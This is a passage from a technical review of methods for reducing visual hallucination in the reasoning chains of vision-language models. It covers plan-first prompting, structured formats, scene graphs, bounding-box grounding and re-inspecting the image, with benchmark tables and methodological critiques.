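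PStar provides a small, more recent test of describing the image during the reasoning. Adding a visual analysis step between the two reasoning steps of the three-step sequence raised Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy on MathVerse from 32.3% to 41.8%, but lowered it on the mixed multiple-choice questions from 59.3% to 58.8%. Even the MathVerse result was only 1.3 points better than with no sequence, so the extra step may have done little more than make up for a poor sequence.

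### Planning before seeing the image

In *Thinking Before Looking*, Zheng, Xu and colleagues (2024) had the model plan its reasoning before they showed it the image. They argue that when a picture resembles something familiar, a model can miss the differences. In their example, a model identifies a well-known optical illusion in a picture that does not contain it.

The method uses three calls to the model:

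1. The model reads only the question and writes a list of steps for examining the image.
2. It receives the image and the list, but not the question, and carries out the steps.
3. It receives the image, the question and its own notes, with an instruction to reconsider the notes before answering.

For the baseball photograph, the plan might be to examine the space between the batter and the catcher and list any small round objects. The model would write this plan before it saw the raised bat, but the question mentions a ball, so the plan cannot be completely free of the suggestion that one is present.

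The table shows accuracy averaged over GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash. The POPE questions are from its hardest group, in which the absent objects asked about are ones that often occur with the objects in the picture.

| Benchmark | Direct answer (%) | Free-form chain (%) | Plan first (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMVP | 51.7 | 53.6 | 59.3 |
| HallusionBench | 59.4 | 62.7 | 65.8 |
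| POPE | 78.6 | 77.5 | 80.1 |
| MathVista | 54.3 | 55.6 | 55.8 |

This study does include a free-form chain from the same models, and the plan-first method did better on all three hallucination benchmarks. On POPE, it beat the free-form chain by 2.6 points on average and was ahead in all four models. MathVista scores hardly changed, perhaps because it is hard to plan, without seeing the diagram, how to answer a question such as whether a labelled quantity is greater than zero.

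The plan-first method used more computation, since it makes more calls and gives the model the image twice. The second look at the image, rather than the planning, could explain the improvement. The instruction to reconsider seems to matter little, since removing it lowered Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy on SEED-Bench, a general benchmark, only from 70.1% to 69.9%. A fairer control would give the model the image twice with a free-form chain of reasoning in between.

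The plan can come from a text-only model such as Qwen-Max, whose plans gave Gemini 1.5 Flash its best result on HallusionBench. But on several benchmarks the method made Qwen-VL Plus less accurate, which Zheng, Xu and colleagues attribute to weaker instruction following. All these models are from 2024 or earlier, and the results may not apply to models that already plan in hidden reasoning.

### The cost of strict formats

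A strict format can make reasoning worse. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam et al., 2024) tested text-only models with several levels of restriction. The strictest was JSON mode, which forces the output into named fields and values. A looser level only requested a format in the prompt, and the loosest let the model answer in ordinary language and then convert the answer into the required format.

Format restrictions lowered reasoning scores, and stricter formats generally lowered them more. Converting a finished answer into the required format barely lowered scores, although the smallest Llama model occasionally made conversion errors. The effect also depended on the task. JSON mode considerably improved Gemini 1.5 Flash's score on DDXPlus, a medical diagnosis dataset, possibly because it limited the model to valid answers.

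These results are disputed. In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt rejected the conclusion on behalf of .txt, a company that makes structured-output software and so has an interest in the matter. According to *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs* (dylancastillo.co, 2024), .txt showed that the losses for Llama-3-8B-Instruct came mostly from poor prompts, unfair comparisons and misuse of an AI system to extract the answers. The same article still concludes that structured output can do harm. In *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues point out that earlier studies reached opposite conclusions, and that some may have used weak controls or tested too few situations.

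A similar drawback appears in vision-language models. Hoang and Hasan (2026), in *The Abstraction Gap in Vision-Language Causal Reasoning*, asked eight models what would happen if something in a photograph changed, for example if a strong wind blew across a beach with umbrellas. In one version, the model first had to write a causal chain such as "strong wind → force on umbrellas → umbrellas topple". Two AI judges scored the text answers from 0 to 10.

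| Model | Text answer only | Text answer after a causal chain |
|---|---|---|
| CogVLM2 | 8.3 | 5.6 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 8.2 | 6.9 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 8.1 | 8.0 |
| InternVL2 | 7.6 | 7.5 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 7.1 | 5.1 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 7.1 | 5.8 |
| LLaVA-RLHF | 6.8 | 1.3 |
| LLaVA-CoT | 3.1 | 6.8 |

Some of the loss comes from models failing to follow the format rather than from worse reasoning. LLaVA-RLHF returned a blank in 76% of cases, and CogVLM2 wrote ordinary text without a causal chain in 81%. Replacing the chain's arrows with commas did not help the weakest models. LLaVA-CoT, which already reasons in stages, gave much better answers when it had to write a causal chain first.

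Four of the models also produced causal chains closer in quality to their text answers when they wrote the text first. For Qwen-VL-Chat, the chain score was 50% below the text score when the chain came first, but only 14% below when it came second. This fits the finding in *Let Me Speak Freely?* that converting a finished answer into a structured format lowers performance only slightly. However, a structure that the model fills in after answering cannot reduce hallucination in the answer, although it may make errors easier to find.

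Newer models perform better with the format. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 8.6 for its text and 8.5 for its causal chains, and Qwen3-VL scored 7.8 and 5.7. Results from 2023 or 2024 models therefore probably overstate how much a format reduces the performance of current ones.

### Fields that must be filled

A required field can encourage a model to invent a value it would not otherwise have given. If a form requires the position of a ball and the image contains no ball, the model still has to name a place, because "there is no ball" does not fit the field. In a free-form chain, the model can leave the ball out.

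PStar's map example shows how a step can suggest what the model writes in it. One of its functions has the model look for errors, and the text for that step begins "Assuming there might be an error". The suspicion was reasonable in this case, but the same step would encourage the model to find errors in an accurate map. LLaVA-CoT's training creates a similar pressure to write a caption, because every training example contains one. Its developers never saw the model depart from the four stages, so the model would presumably write a caption even for a blank image.

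One remedy is to allow "cannot tell" as a value in every field. A field about the ball should then accept at least a location, "not present" and "cannot tell". The last two differ because a ball could be hidden behind the catcher. A model can then express doubt about one detail and still answer the rest of the question.

Offering the option does not guarantee that the model will use it. In the grey-image tests by Kancheti and colleagues, for example, models often guessed instead, especially when they wrote a reasoning chain. How much guessing pays depends on the rewards used in training. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses *c* points and "unknown" earns nothing. A model that is right with probability *p* gains from answering when

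$$p - c(1-p) > 0, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

If wrong answers carry no penalty, guessing always improves the model's expected score. With a penalty of 1 point, the model should answer only when it is more than 50% sure, and with a penalty of 3 points, only when it is more than 75% sure. Rewarding the model for filling in every field weakens the incentive to leave uncertain answers blank, and so does a scoring rule that counts a blank as a failure, as Hoang and Hasan's does.

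An "unknown" option could also make a model too cautious. With PStar, the models invented fewer objects on POPE but missed more real ones. None of the studies discussed here compares the same form with and without an "unknown" option. A useful test would include both fields whose values are visible and fields whose values are not, and would count unnecessary "unknowns" as well as false values.

### Training on causal chains

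Hoang and Hasan also tested whether training models to write structured chains affects hallucination. They fine-tuned five models on 45,000 examples about 5,000 photographs. A third of the examples were simple questions about what the image shows, and the rest included a causal chain. The table shows results before and after training. The MMHal column gives the share of answers with a hallucination.

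| Model | POPE accuracy (%) | MMHal hallucination rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT | 86 → 86 | 51 → 52 |
| LLaVA-CoT | 85 → 85 | 41 → 43 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 83 → 82 | 48 → 43 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 81 → 81 | 65 → 67 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 71 → 70 | 65 → 60 |

POPE accuracy changed by at most one point. The hallucination rate on MMHal fell by 5 points in two models and rose slightly in the other three. MMHal has only 96 questions, so 5 points is about five answers. Hoang and Hasan conclude that models represent the existence of objects and the relations between them separately.

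The result is limited evidence against structured formats, because most of the models did not learn the format well. MiniGPT-4's score for causal chains on the harder questions fell from 2.1 to 0.5 out of 10 after training, and mPLUG-Owl2's stayed below 1. Qwen-VL-Chat is more informative, since its score rose from 4.3 to 6.5 while its POPE accuracy stayed almost the same. But the causal chains mostly describe imaginary events, such as umbrellas blowing away, whereas POPE tests whether a model can tell if an object is in the picture. There is no obvious reason why training on the chains would improve POPE accuracy.

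The researchers also trained copies of LLaVA-NeXT and MiniGPT-4 without the causal chains, so that each model could be compared with a version that differed only in whether its training included them. The versions trained with and without chains wrote causal chains of almost equal quality. However, the paper gives no POPE or MMHal scores for the versions trained without chains, so it does not show whether the chains changed the hallucination rate.

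## Scene graphs and coordinates as reasoning formats

A stage labelled "description" limits the kind of statement a model is supposed to write, but the model can still put any sentence there. Scene graphs and coordinates are stricter. A scene graph has separate entries for objects, their attributes and their relations, and coordinates tie an entry to a place in the image. Both formats make false visual claims easier to find. There is much less evidence that they make such claims rarer, because most studies of these formats measure accuracy instead.

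### One false entry in a scene graph

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SceneAlign*, define a scene graph as

$$SG = (E, A, R)$$

where *E* is the set of objects, *A* pairs objects with attributes, and *R* contains relations between two objects. For the baseball photograph, a model might write this graph in JSON:

```json
{
  "objects": ["batter", "bat", "catcher", "umpire", "ball"],
  "attributes": [["batter", "red shirt"], ["bat", "raised"],
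                 ["catcher", "crouching"], ["ball", "white"]],
  "relations": [["batter", "holds", "bat"],
                ["catcher", "behind", "batter"],
                ["umpire", "behind", "catcher"],
                ["ball", "in front of", "batter"]]
}
```

Suppose a model is asked whether the pitcher has thrown the ball yet. It answers yes because the last relation places the ball in front of the batter, but the photograph shows no ball and so cannot support that answer.

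Three of the graph's 13 entries are false, all because of one mistake. In the earlier free-form chain, the same mistake made one of three claims false. It therefore produces more false claims in the graph, but a smaller share of the total (23% against 33%).

The mistake is easier to catch in the graph because a person or a second model can check each listed object against the picture. If there is no ball, its listed colour and position are wrong too. But a program that checks only the graph would miss the mistake, since every relation refers to a listed object and no entries conflict. The format does not make the model check the picture for the ball, and once the ball is listed, the other fields prompt the model to add details about it.

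### Prompting for a graph

*Compositional Chain-of-Thought Prompting for Large Multimodal Models* (Mitra, Huang and colleagues, 2023) introduced scene graphs as a reasoning step that needs no training. The step is meant to stop models from treating an image as a "bag of objects", where they recognise two wrestlers but not which one is hitting the other.

Their method calls the model twice. The first prompt contains the image, the question and an instruction to write a JSON graph of the relevant objects, attributes and relations. The second contains the image, the graph and the question. Including the question in the first prompt keeps the graph relevant, but a question about a ball could also lead the model to list a ball that isn't in the image.

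The table compares this method with direct answers and with free-form reasoning prompted by "Let's think step-by-step." SEEDBench is a general benchmark. In Winoground, models must match two pictures with two captions that differ mainly in which object does what. All scores are percentages.

| Model | SEEDBench: direct | Free-form | Graph | Winoground: direct | Free-form | Graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
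| InstructBLIP-13B | 48.2 | 37.6 | 56.9 | 4.5 | 6.0 | 11.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 68.2 | 66.7 | 69.7 | 17.3 | 19.8 | 22.3 |
| SPHINX | 71.6 | 70.3 | 74.2 | 16.3 | 21.5 | 22.5 |
| GPT-4V | 69.1 | 72.5 | 74.0 | 33.5 | 41.0 | 43.3 |

The graph did best in every case. Neither benchmark measures hallucination, but a third, WHOOPS!, comes closer by asking about pictures that defy common sense, where a language prior is likely to mislead the model. LLaVA-1.5 scored 47.3% when answering directly, 46.6% with a free-form chain and 61.2% with a graph. GPT-4V's scores differed little (64.8%, 65.5% and 67.8%). Mitra and colleagues scored only the answers, so the results do not show how many of the graphs' entries were true.

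Further tests on LLaVA-1.5-13B separate the effect of the graph's structure from the effect of describing the image. On a subset of SEEDBench, the model scored 69.9% when answering directly, 70.7% after writing an ordinary caption and 72.1% after writing a graph, so the structure may account for more of the gain than the description. Asking for a box around each object lowered the score to 70.5%. Varying the graph's length limit from 128 to 1,024 tokens changed the score by at most 0.6 points, which gives little evidence that a longer graph does harm by itself. The smaller LLaVA-1.5-7B did not benefit from graphs.

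### Training models to reason from graphs

In *Scene Graph Thinking*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL models to write reasoning chains based on scene graphs. To build a graph for each training image, Qwen2.5-VL-72B first lists the main objects with their attributes and bounding boxes, then examines an enlarged crop of each object to find its parts. Other programs outline the objects and estimate their distance from the camera. The pipeline then derives the relations from the boxes, distances and parts, because models are unreliable at naming relations directly.

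A language model then turns the graphs into 120,000 training examples. Most include a chain that gives each object's name, box and depth range in separate tags, so the trained model writes a path through a graph rather than the whole graph. When asked whether a jar is left or right of a pitcher, the trained model wrote that the jar spans 564 to 671 horizontally and the pitcher 770 to 908, and correctly answered "left", while the base model had answered "right".

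The same layout can produce meaningless entries. A bar chart is flat, but in one example the model gave two bars a depth range of 107 to 115 and still answered correctly.

Gemini-3-Pro checked 1,000 of the raw graphs and rated 94.5% of the objects and 92.9% of the relations correct. The graphs averaged 22 objects and 26 relations, so each had about three errors on average. After filtering, human spot checks found faults in fewer than 1% of the training examples. The researchers did not measure how many objects the graphs left out.

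After this supervised training, a reinforcement learning stage rewards each chain according to

$$R = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t + \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t + r_{\text{answer}} + r_{\text{format}}$$

*T* is the number of objects in the chain. The grounding score *g*<sub>t</sub> is 1 if a vision-language model judges that the crop inside the box matches the object's description, and 0 otherwise. A text-only judge assigns the relevance score *r*<sub>t</sub>, which runs from 0 to 1. *A* is now the set of objects named in the question or the answer. There is no separate reward for relations, because several relations can be true of the same two objects.

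The reward does not always favour true entries as strongly as it seems to. Suppose the question is whether the baseball photograph contains a ball, and a chain lists the batter, the catcher, the umpire and an invented ball. Three of the four crops match, which earns 0.75 for grounding. If the text-only judge gives the ball full marks for relevance because the question names it, and gives the others nothing, the chain earns another 1, for a total of 1.75 before the format reward. A chain that lists only the three people and answers no gets 1 for grounding, 0 for relevance and 1 for the right answer, for a total of 2. Without the reward for the answer, the chain with the invented ball would score higher, by 1.75 to 1.

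The training improved the 7-billion-parameter model's score on all eight benchmarks.

| Benchmark | What it mainly tests | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VStarBench | Small details in large images | 76.4 | 89.0 |
| HRBench-4K | Small details in large images | 68.8 | 76.5 |
| HRBench-8K | Small details in large images | 65.3 | 73.4 |
| CV-Bench 2D | Counting and position | 73.6 | 79.4 |
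| CV-Bench 3D | Depth and distance | 73.3 | 80.5 |
| MMStar | General understanding | 60.3 | 62.3 |
| RefCOCO | Locating a described object | 88.1 | 89.8 |
| ChartQA | Reading charts | 85.6 | 87.2 |

None of the eight benchmarks measures hallucination. The largest gain, on VStarBench, may also come partly from training on similar examples, because 20,000 of the 26,000 reinforcement learning examples came from that benchmark's training set.

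Yang and colleagues tested the chain's contribution by training copies of the 3-billion-parameter model on the same data with different parts of the chain. They measured these scores before reinforcement learning.

| Training | VStarBench (%) | CV-Bench 2D (%) | CV-Bench 3D (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4 | 67.0 | 66.5 |
| Answers without chains | 79.1 | 72.8 | 66.4 |
| Chains with object names | 79.9 | 72.3 | 65.7 |
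| Chains with boxes | 80.6 | 75.0 | 66.1 |
| Chains with names, boxes and depths | 83.2 | 75.5 | 69.7 |

Most of the gain on CV-Bench 2D came from the questions and answers alone. Boxes then helped with positions in the picture, and the full chain with depths helped with distance from the camera. Every chain in this comparison used tags, so the comparison cannot show whether a free-form chain with the same facts would have done as well.

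Rewarding accurate boxes without rewarding relevance lowered scores on all three benchmarks by 0.9 to 1.7 points compared with ordinary reinforcement learning. The researchers suspect that the model earned the reward by boxing prominent objects unrelated to the question. Adding these boxes would also lower the share of false claims in a reasoning chain without correcting any errors.

### Graphs as training material

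*SceneAlign* uses scene graphs only during training, and it reports results on a hallucination benchmark. GPT-4o creates a scene graph of each image, and the model being trained writes a reasoning chain from it. Software then corrupts the graph, and the model writes a plausible but faulty chain from the corrupted version. The model then learns to prefer the chain from the original graph.

There are four kinds of corruption. In the baseball photograph, "swap" would put the batter behind the catcher, "replace" might make the umpire crouch instead of the catcher, "shorten" would drop the raised bat, and "overthink" would add a detail irrelevant to the question. The table shows the share of HallusionBench questions answered correctly.

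| Model | Before training (%) | Trained on good chains (%) | Also trained to prefer them (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 34.3 | 53.3 | 58.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 57.3 | 60.3 | 62.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 57.7 | 62.1 | 65.4 |
| InternVL3-8B | 49.6 | 57.8 | 61.7 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 26.8 | 39.4 | 46.9 |

Two of the starting scores are far below the 50% expected from guessing on yes/no questions, so those models were probably giving unusable answers. Much of their improvement could come from learning to give usable ones. Preference training added 2.5 to 7.5 points beyond training on the good chains. For LLaVA-NeXT, two earlier methods that build faulty chains without a graph reached only about 42%, which suggests that the graphs made the faulty chains more useful for training.

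However, the faulty chains may not teach a model much about invented objects. According to the paper's formulas, the "replace" and "overthink" corruptions draw on other entries in the same graph, so they mix up things that are in the picture and would not add a ball that isn't there.

### Reasoning steps with boxes

A reasoning chain can use coordinates without a full scene graph. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Grounded Chain-of-Thought for Multimodal Large Language Models*, built a dataset of 24,022 such chains about 5,033 images and kept 994 examples for testing. For a question about the colour of a plate held by a woman beside a man, the chain gives a box for the man, then the woman, then the plate, and ends with the answer "white".

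They use three measures. Answer accuracy is the share of answers that match the reference. Grounding accuracy is the share of final boxes whose overlap with the reference box exceeds 0.5. Overlap here means the area the two boxes share divided by the area that at least one of them covers, usually called intersection over union. The third measure, answer-grounding consistency, is

$$\text{consistency} = \frac{\text{both right}}{\text{both right} + \text{only answer right} + \text{only box right}}$$

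Questions where both the answer and the box are wrong do not count. The table shows averages over the dataset's three question types. The untrained models gave an answer first and then a box.

| Model | Answers right (%) | Boxes right (%) | Consistency (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 70.0 | 9.8 | 10.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, trained on grounded chains | 74.5 | 63.3 | 58.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 70.6 | 12.7 | 13.1 |
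| LLaVA-1.5-13B, trained on grounded chains | 76.4 | 67.1 | 61.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 71.8 | 48.5 | 47.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 73.1 | 64.3 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 74.8 | 39.6 | 39.0 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 66.5 | 43.8 | 37.8 |
| InternVL2.5-38B | 67.0 | 47.2 | 42.2 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 65.2 | 40.1 | 35.4 |

Larger models were not clearly more reliable, since the largest model in each of the Qwen and InternVL families was less consistent than a smaller one. The order of the output mattered a great deal. When asked for the box before the answer, Qwen2.5-VL-72B got 75.4% of the boxes right, the best result of any model, but its answer accuracy fell to 9.6%. It got only 23.3% on questions that ask whether a description is correct, so it was probably failing to give its answers in the expected form.

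Training raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's consistency by 48 points but its answer accuracy by only 4.5. The paper presents the higher consistency as a reduction in hallucination, but the increase could come mostly from learning to draw boxes, since a model that rarely places a box correctly cannot be consistent, however well it recognizes what is in the image. The researchers also did not train a copy on the same questions without boxes, so the small gain in accuracy may have nothing to do with the format.

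The published figures also give a rough indication of whether correct answers tend to come with correct boxes. On questions about whether a description is correct, the trained LLaVA-1.5-7B got 88.3% of the answers and 61.7% of the boxes right. If the two were unrelated, both would be right 54.5% of the time, and the model's consistency of 56.9% implies that both were right 54.4% of the time. On questions that ask what an object is, both were right in about 47% of cases, compared with 38% expected by chance. The box and the answer therefore seem to be linked when the model has to identify the object in the box, but hardly at all when it only has to say yes or no.

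### Whether grounding training reduces hallucination

Learning to locate objects might teach a model not to mention objects it cannot locate. Geigle, Timofte and Glavaš (2024) tested this in *Does Object Grounding Really Reduce Hallucination of Large Vision-Language Models?* by training the same models with and without grounding data. The copies trained with grounding data learned to match descriptions with bounding boxes, to write captions that include boxes, or both.

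Earlier support for the idea came mainly from yes/no tests such as POPE. Geigle and colleagues argue that these tests poorly predict hallucination in free captions. A yes/no question names the object to look for, but a model writing a caption must choose which objects to mention. The study therefore used both kinds of test and added images from Objects365, a dataset with 365 kinds of object, because models have often been trained on the COCO photographs.

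The table compares models trained without grounding data with copies trained on both grounding tasks. The yes/no questions are about Objects365 objects outside COCO's 80 categories. In the hardest set, the absent objects are ones that often appear in other images with the objects pictured.

| Language model used | False object mentions, COCO captions (%) | False object mentions, Objects365 captions (%) | Yes/no accuracy, random absent objects (%) | Yes/no accuracy, hardest absent objects (%) |
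|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 3.8 → 3.6 | 14.5 → 12.5 | 78.5 → 67.6 | 58.2 → 61.3 |
| Phi-3 | 3.3 → 3.7 | 13.0 → 12.3 | 79.1 → 77.0 | 66.4 → 68.3 |
| Vicuna | 3.7 → 3.6 | 12.4 → 12.6 | 78.8 → 77.9 | 64.1 → 65.8 |

Grounding training made little difference to captions. In the yes/no tests, all three models improved on the hardest questions and got worse on the easiest. This pattern would result if the training made the models less likely to answer yes, but no better at recognizing which objects are there.

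Adding grounded captions to the training raised the Vicuna model's accuracy at locating described objects on RefCOCO from 62% to 74%, but hallucination did not fall comparably.

Writing bounding boxes into the captions reduced the share of false object mentions on Objects365 by between 0 and 2.4 points, but the captions also mentioned fewer objects. In one caption, the model invented a woman in a painting and drew a box for her. In another, it drew a box around a rhinoceros and called it an elephant. ViGoRL similarly gave coordinates for a cave in a blank image.

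Geigle and colleagues trained their models on a small scale and do not rule out an effect with more data. The figures in the table are based on captions that averaged only about ten words, although they also tested longer ones. The models did not write reasoning chains.

*PostAlign* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports better results with a different design. Its model produces a special location token rather than writing coordinates as text, and a separate module uses that token's internal vector to draw a box and an outline. If the object is absent, the model produces a "reject" token instead, and the module draws nothing.

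On the hardest POPE questions, training LLaVA-1.5-7B to write boxes as text raised accuracy from 78.2% to at most 80.6%. The full system reached 82.3%. Tests on HaloQuest, a benchmark of misleading questions, show which part helped most:

| Version | Question assumes something false (%) | Image lacks the information (%) | Image is hard to read (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No visual grounding | 2.0 | 2.5 | 23.5 |
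| Boxes and outlines | 9.9 | 9.9 | 33.9 |
| Boxes, outlines and the reject token | 33.2 | 31.4 | 38.3 |

When a question assumed something false, boxes and outlines added 8 points and the reject token added another 23. Learning to say that an object is absent seems to matter more than learning to locate one that is present. The reject token is also a working example of a field that accepts "not present" as a value. But it depends on training examples about absent objects, so those examples may explain the gain just as well.

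Both papers find that boxes written as text have small effects, so they conflict less than their conclusions suggest. *PostAlign* does not test free captions for hallucination, so it does not answer Geigle and colleagues' main objection.

Later work studies reasoning chains instead of captions, and false claims are still common in them. *Faithful GRPO* (2026) reports an average visual accuracy score of 72.7% for a model's chains, so more than a quarter of the claims about the image were wrong. It also finds that training for correct answers often makes the reasoning worse. Ma and colleagues were still able to reduce hallucination in GRIT-3B, which already writes bounding boxes as it reasons, by changing how it picks words.

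### What a box lets a checker do

When a reasoning step includes coordinates, as in the earlier baseball example, a person can check it by looking only at the crop. A program can run an object detector on the crop or compare the box with one that a person drew. It can't do either for a sentence such as "a raised bat means a pitch", which doesn't specify a location in the image. Coordinates also let a program check some relations by arithmetic, as with the jar and the pitcher, but checking relations such as "holds" or "looks at" still requires someone to interpret the picture.

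A claim that something is absent has no box. To check "there is no ball", someone has to search the whole photograph.

Automatic comparison also penalizes the same position error more heavily for small objects. In the earlier example, the ball's box is 18 pixels square. Moving it 6 pixels sideways lowers its overlap with the original to 0.5, which would fail the usual test. The same shift leaves the batter's 160-pixel-wide box with an overlap of 0.93. *SER* (2026) gives similar reasons for calling overlap a poor proxy for valid evidence in video, and adds that several different regions can support the same answer. It instead uses a second model to judge the content of each cited region, so the check depends on that model's visual accuracy.

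Points are even harder to score. Unlike a box, a point does not show how far an object extends. In *Thinking with Visual Grounding* (2026), rewarding accurate boxes improved average accuracy on all six benchmarks, especially on spatial questions, while a similar reward for points had no clear benefit.

*RegionReasoner* (2026) goes further and penalises invented coordinates during training. But it evaluates its models only by how well their regions match the reference regions, so the results don't show whether the accompanying sentences became more accurate.

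A model can box the right region and still misread what is in it. *iVGR* (2026) describes a model that boxed the right storage container but misread the hazard numbers on its label. In another case, the model boxed only some of the computers on a table and miscounted them. It answered both questions correctly when it reasoned in plain text.

### Boxes that the answer does not use

A model can also cite the right region and base its answer on something else. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy (2026), in *Does the Model Use What It Cites?*, tested this in video models with 2 billion to 3 billion parameters. Each step of a chain contains a small question, its answer, a time span and a box. The researchers blacked out the cited boxes and ran the model again, then did the same with boxes of equal size at random positions in the same frames. The difference in how many correct answers became wrong is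 the "cite gap":

$$\Delta = f_{\text{cited}} - f_{\text{random}}$$

On CLEVRER, a set of simulated videos of colliding objects, blacking out the cited boxes turned 9.7% of correct answers wrong, compared with 4.5% for random boxes. On NExT-QA, which uses real videos, the figures were 2.3% and 2.1% respectively. The NExT-QA answers hardly depended on the cited boxes, yet the boxes passed an accuracy check on both datasets, so that check can't be used to tell whether answers depend on the boxes.

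Part of the explanation is that the model could see the same object in other frames. The named objects in NExT-QA were typically visible in 14 of the 16 frames, while a citation covered only two. Blacking out the named objects in every frame made 10.2% of correct answers wrong, compared with 5.5% for the control. The model therefore used the objects it named to some extent, but rarely needed the particular boxes it cited.

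*H-GRPO* (2026) reports the opposite result for still images, where removing the cited regions substantially changed the model's ability to answer. In a single image, covering an object usually hides the only view of it, so whether a box appears to matter depends partly on how much other evidence the input contains.

Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy also trained one model on a mixture of grounded CLEVRER and NExT-QA chains, and another on the same questions with only the answers. On CLEVRER, the model trained with chains got 73.9% of the answer options right, and the model trained without them got 90.6%. A model trained only on CLEVRER chains reached 85.1%, so mixing two styles of chain probably caused part of the loss.

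## Fresh looks at the image and checks on each step

A structured format can show where to check a claim but does not do the checking, so systems that use one often add a second look at the image or another model that judges each step. Several methods add these checks to free-form reasoning instead, and on a few benchmarks they have raised scores more than structured formats have. Most of these methods need extra computation or a second model, and few studies of them measure the share of visual claims that are false.

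### Putting the image back into the chain

Sun, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Visual Forgetting via Take-along Visual Conditioning for Multi-modal Long CoT Reasoning*, tested how much a reasoning model still uses the image late in its reasoning chain. They let QVQ-72B-Preview reason normally, cut each chain at one of eight points, removed the image and had the model finish from the text alone. The questions came from MathVista, excluding the 31% that the model could answer without the image. Accuracy was 43.1% with the image present throughout and 40.9% when it was removed halfway through. Removing it early lowered accuracy by about 20%.

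The researchers call this visual forgetting and conclude that the model relies too much on its own text. But the model had the image while it wrote the first half of each chain, so it may already have recorded every length and angle it needed. Relying on that text is harmful only if the text is wrong or incomplete.

Their remedy, Take-along Visual Conditioning, inserts the image again during reasoning. For training, they add a sentence such as "Let me see the image again" halfway through a reasoning chain, followed by the image and a new caption. When the trained model answers a question, the system compresses the image by averaging its tokens and reinserts it partway through the reasoning. In the image-swap test by Shi and colleagues, models often wrote a similar sentence and then ignored the new picture. Take-along Visual Conditioning pairs the sentence with another copy of the image, which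 also raises the image's share of the context.

The method beat the previous best results on five mathematics benchmarks by an average of 3.4 points. This gain in accuracy doesn't show that the models hallucinated less. The trained models also learned from roughly 200,000 reasoning chains written by QVQ, which could explain part of their lead over other systems. *Remember-R1* (2026) instead uses reinforcement learning to reward a model for relying on visual evidence throughout its original chain.

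### Cropping and zooming

A crop can show the model more detail than the whole image does, if it covers the right place. Xi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ClueTracer*, use the model's own attention to choose the crops, without further training. The model first writes an ordinary free-form chain. The software then finds the question tokens whose attention varies most over the course of the chain, which might include "ball" in "Is there a ball in the picture?" It gives each image token *v* a score:

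$$T(v) = \sum_{t} \Big(\sum_{q} A_{t,q}\Big)\, A_{t,v}$$

*A*<sub>t,q</sub> is the attention from token *t* of the chain to the key question token *q*, and *A*<sub>t,v</sub> is the attention from *t* to image token *v*. An image token scores highly if the model attended to it while also attending to the key words. The software groups the high-scoring tokens into rectangles and crops them. The model then answers again, using the whole image and the crops. The table shows accuracy before and after adding the crops.

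| Model | HallusionBench (%) | POPE (%) | MMVP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-OneVision | 35.4 → 49.2 | 70.2 → 77.0 | 23.3 → 46.0 |
| Ocean-R1 | 48.9 → 63.5 | 86.8 → 85.8 | 47.3 → 50.0 |
| MM-Eureka | 58.5 → 65.1 | 75.0 → 81.4 | 44.7 → 50.0 |
| Orsta-R1 | 55.5 → 60.1 | 71.4 → 83.0 | 38.0 → 53.3 |

Two of the models started below 50% on HallusionBench, so, as with *SceneAlign*, part of their gain may come from giving more usable answers.

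The gains do not seem to come from the second attempt alone, because accuracy depended heavily on the choice of crop. On VMCBench, a multiple-choice benchmark, crops chosen only by the chain's attention to the image gave 72.5% accuracy, about the same as using no crops. Crops chosen only by the link between question and image lowered accuracy to 48.8%.

One comparison in the paper probably overstates the benefit. It gives Ocean-R1 73.8% on VMCBench without the method and 80.3% with it, but the main results list 77.0% for Ocean-R1 with the method, and 80.3% is MM-Eureka's score. If the main results are right, Ocean-R1 gained 3.2 points instead of 6.5. The method also doubled the running time, from 0.9 to 1.8 hours.

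### A fresh look when the model is unsure

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *See It, Say It, Sorted*, look at the image again only at uncertain moments. Their method, ECRD, needs no training and leaves the chain free-form. It works as follows:

1. The model describes the image. This description is the first entry in a list of evidence sentences.
2. At each step of the chain, the model computes probabilities for the next token as usual. ECRD keeps the most likely tokens, cutting the list off at the largest drop in probability.
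3. ECRD measures how likely the model would be to write each remaining token at every position in the evidence sentences, and averages the results. It rescales these averages so that their total matches that of the original probabilities.
4. It mixes the original probability *p* of each remaining token *w* with the rescaled evidence score *r*:

$$p_{\text{mix}}(w) = \alpha\, p(w) + (1-\alpha)\, r(w)$$

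5. If the two leading tokens are still within 0.08 of each other, the small GRIT-3B model examines the image. It receives the end of the chain and the remaining tokens, but not the question. It picks one token and writes a sentence of evidence, which joins the list for later steps.

The weight α is the model's highest original probability, so the evidence counts for little when the model is confident.

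In one example, the model had to read a price tag behind a box of bananas. For the first digit, it gave "5" a probability of 0.498 and "3" a probability of 0.483. The evidence scores were 0.503 and 0.478, so the mixed probability of "5" was

$$0.498 \times 0.498 + 0.502 \times 0.503 \approx 0.501$$

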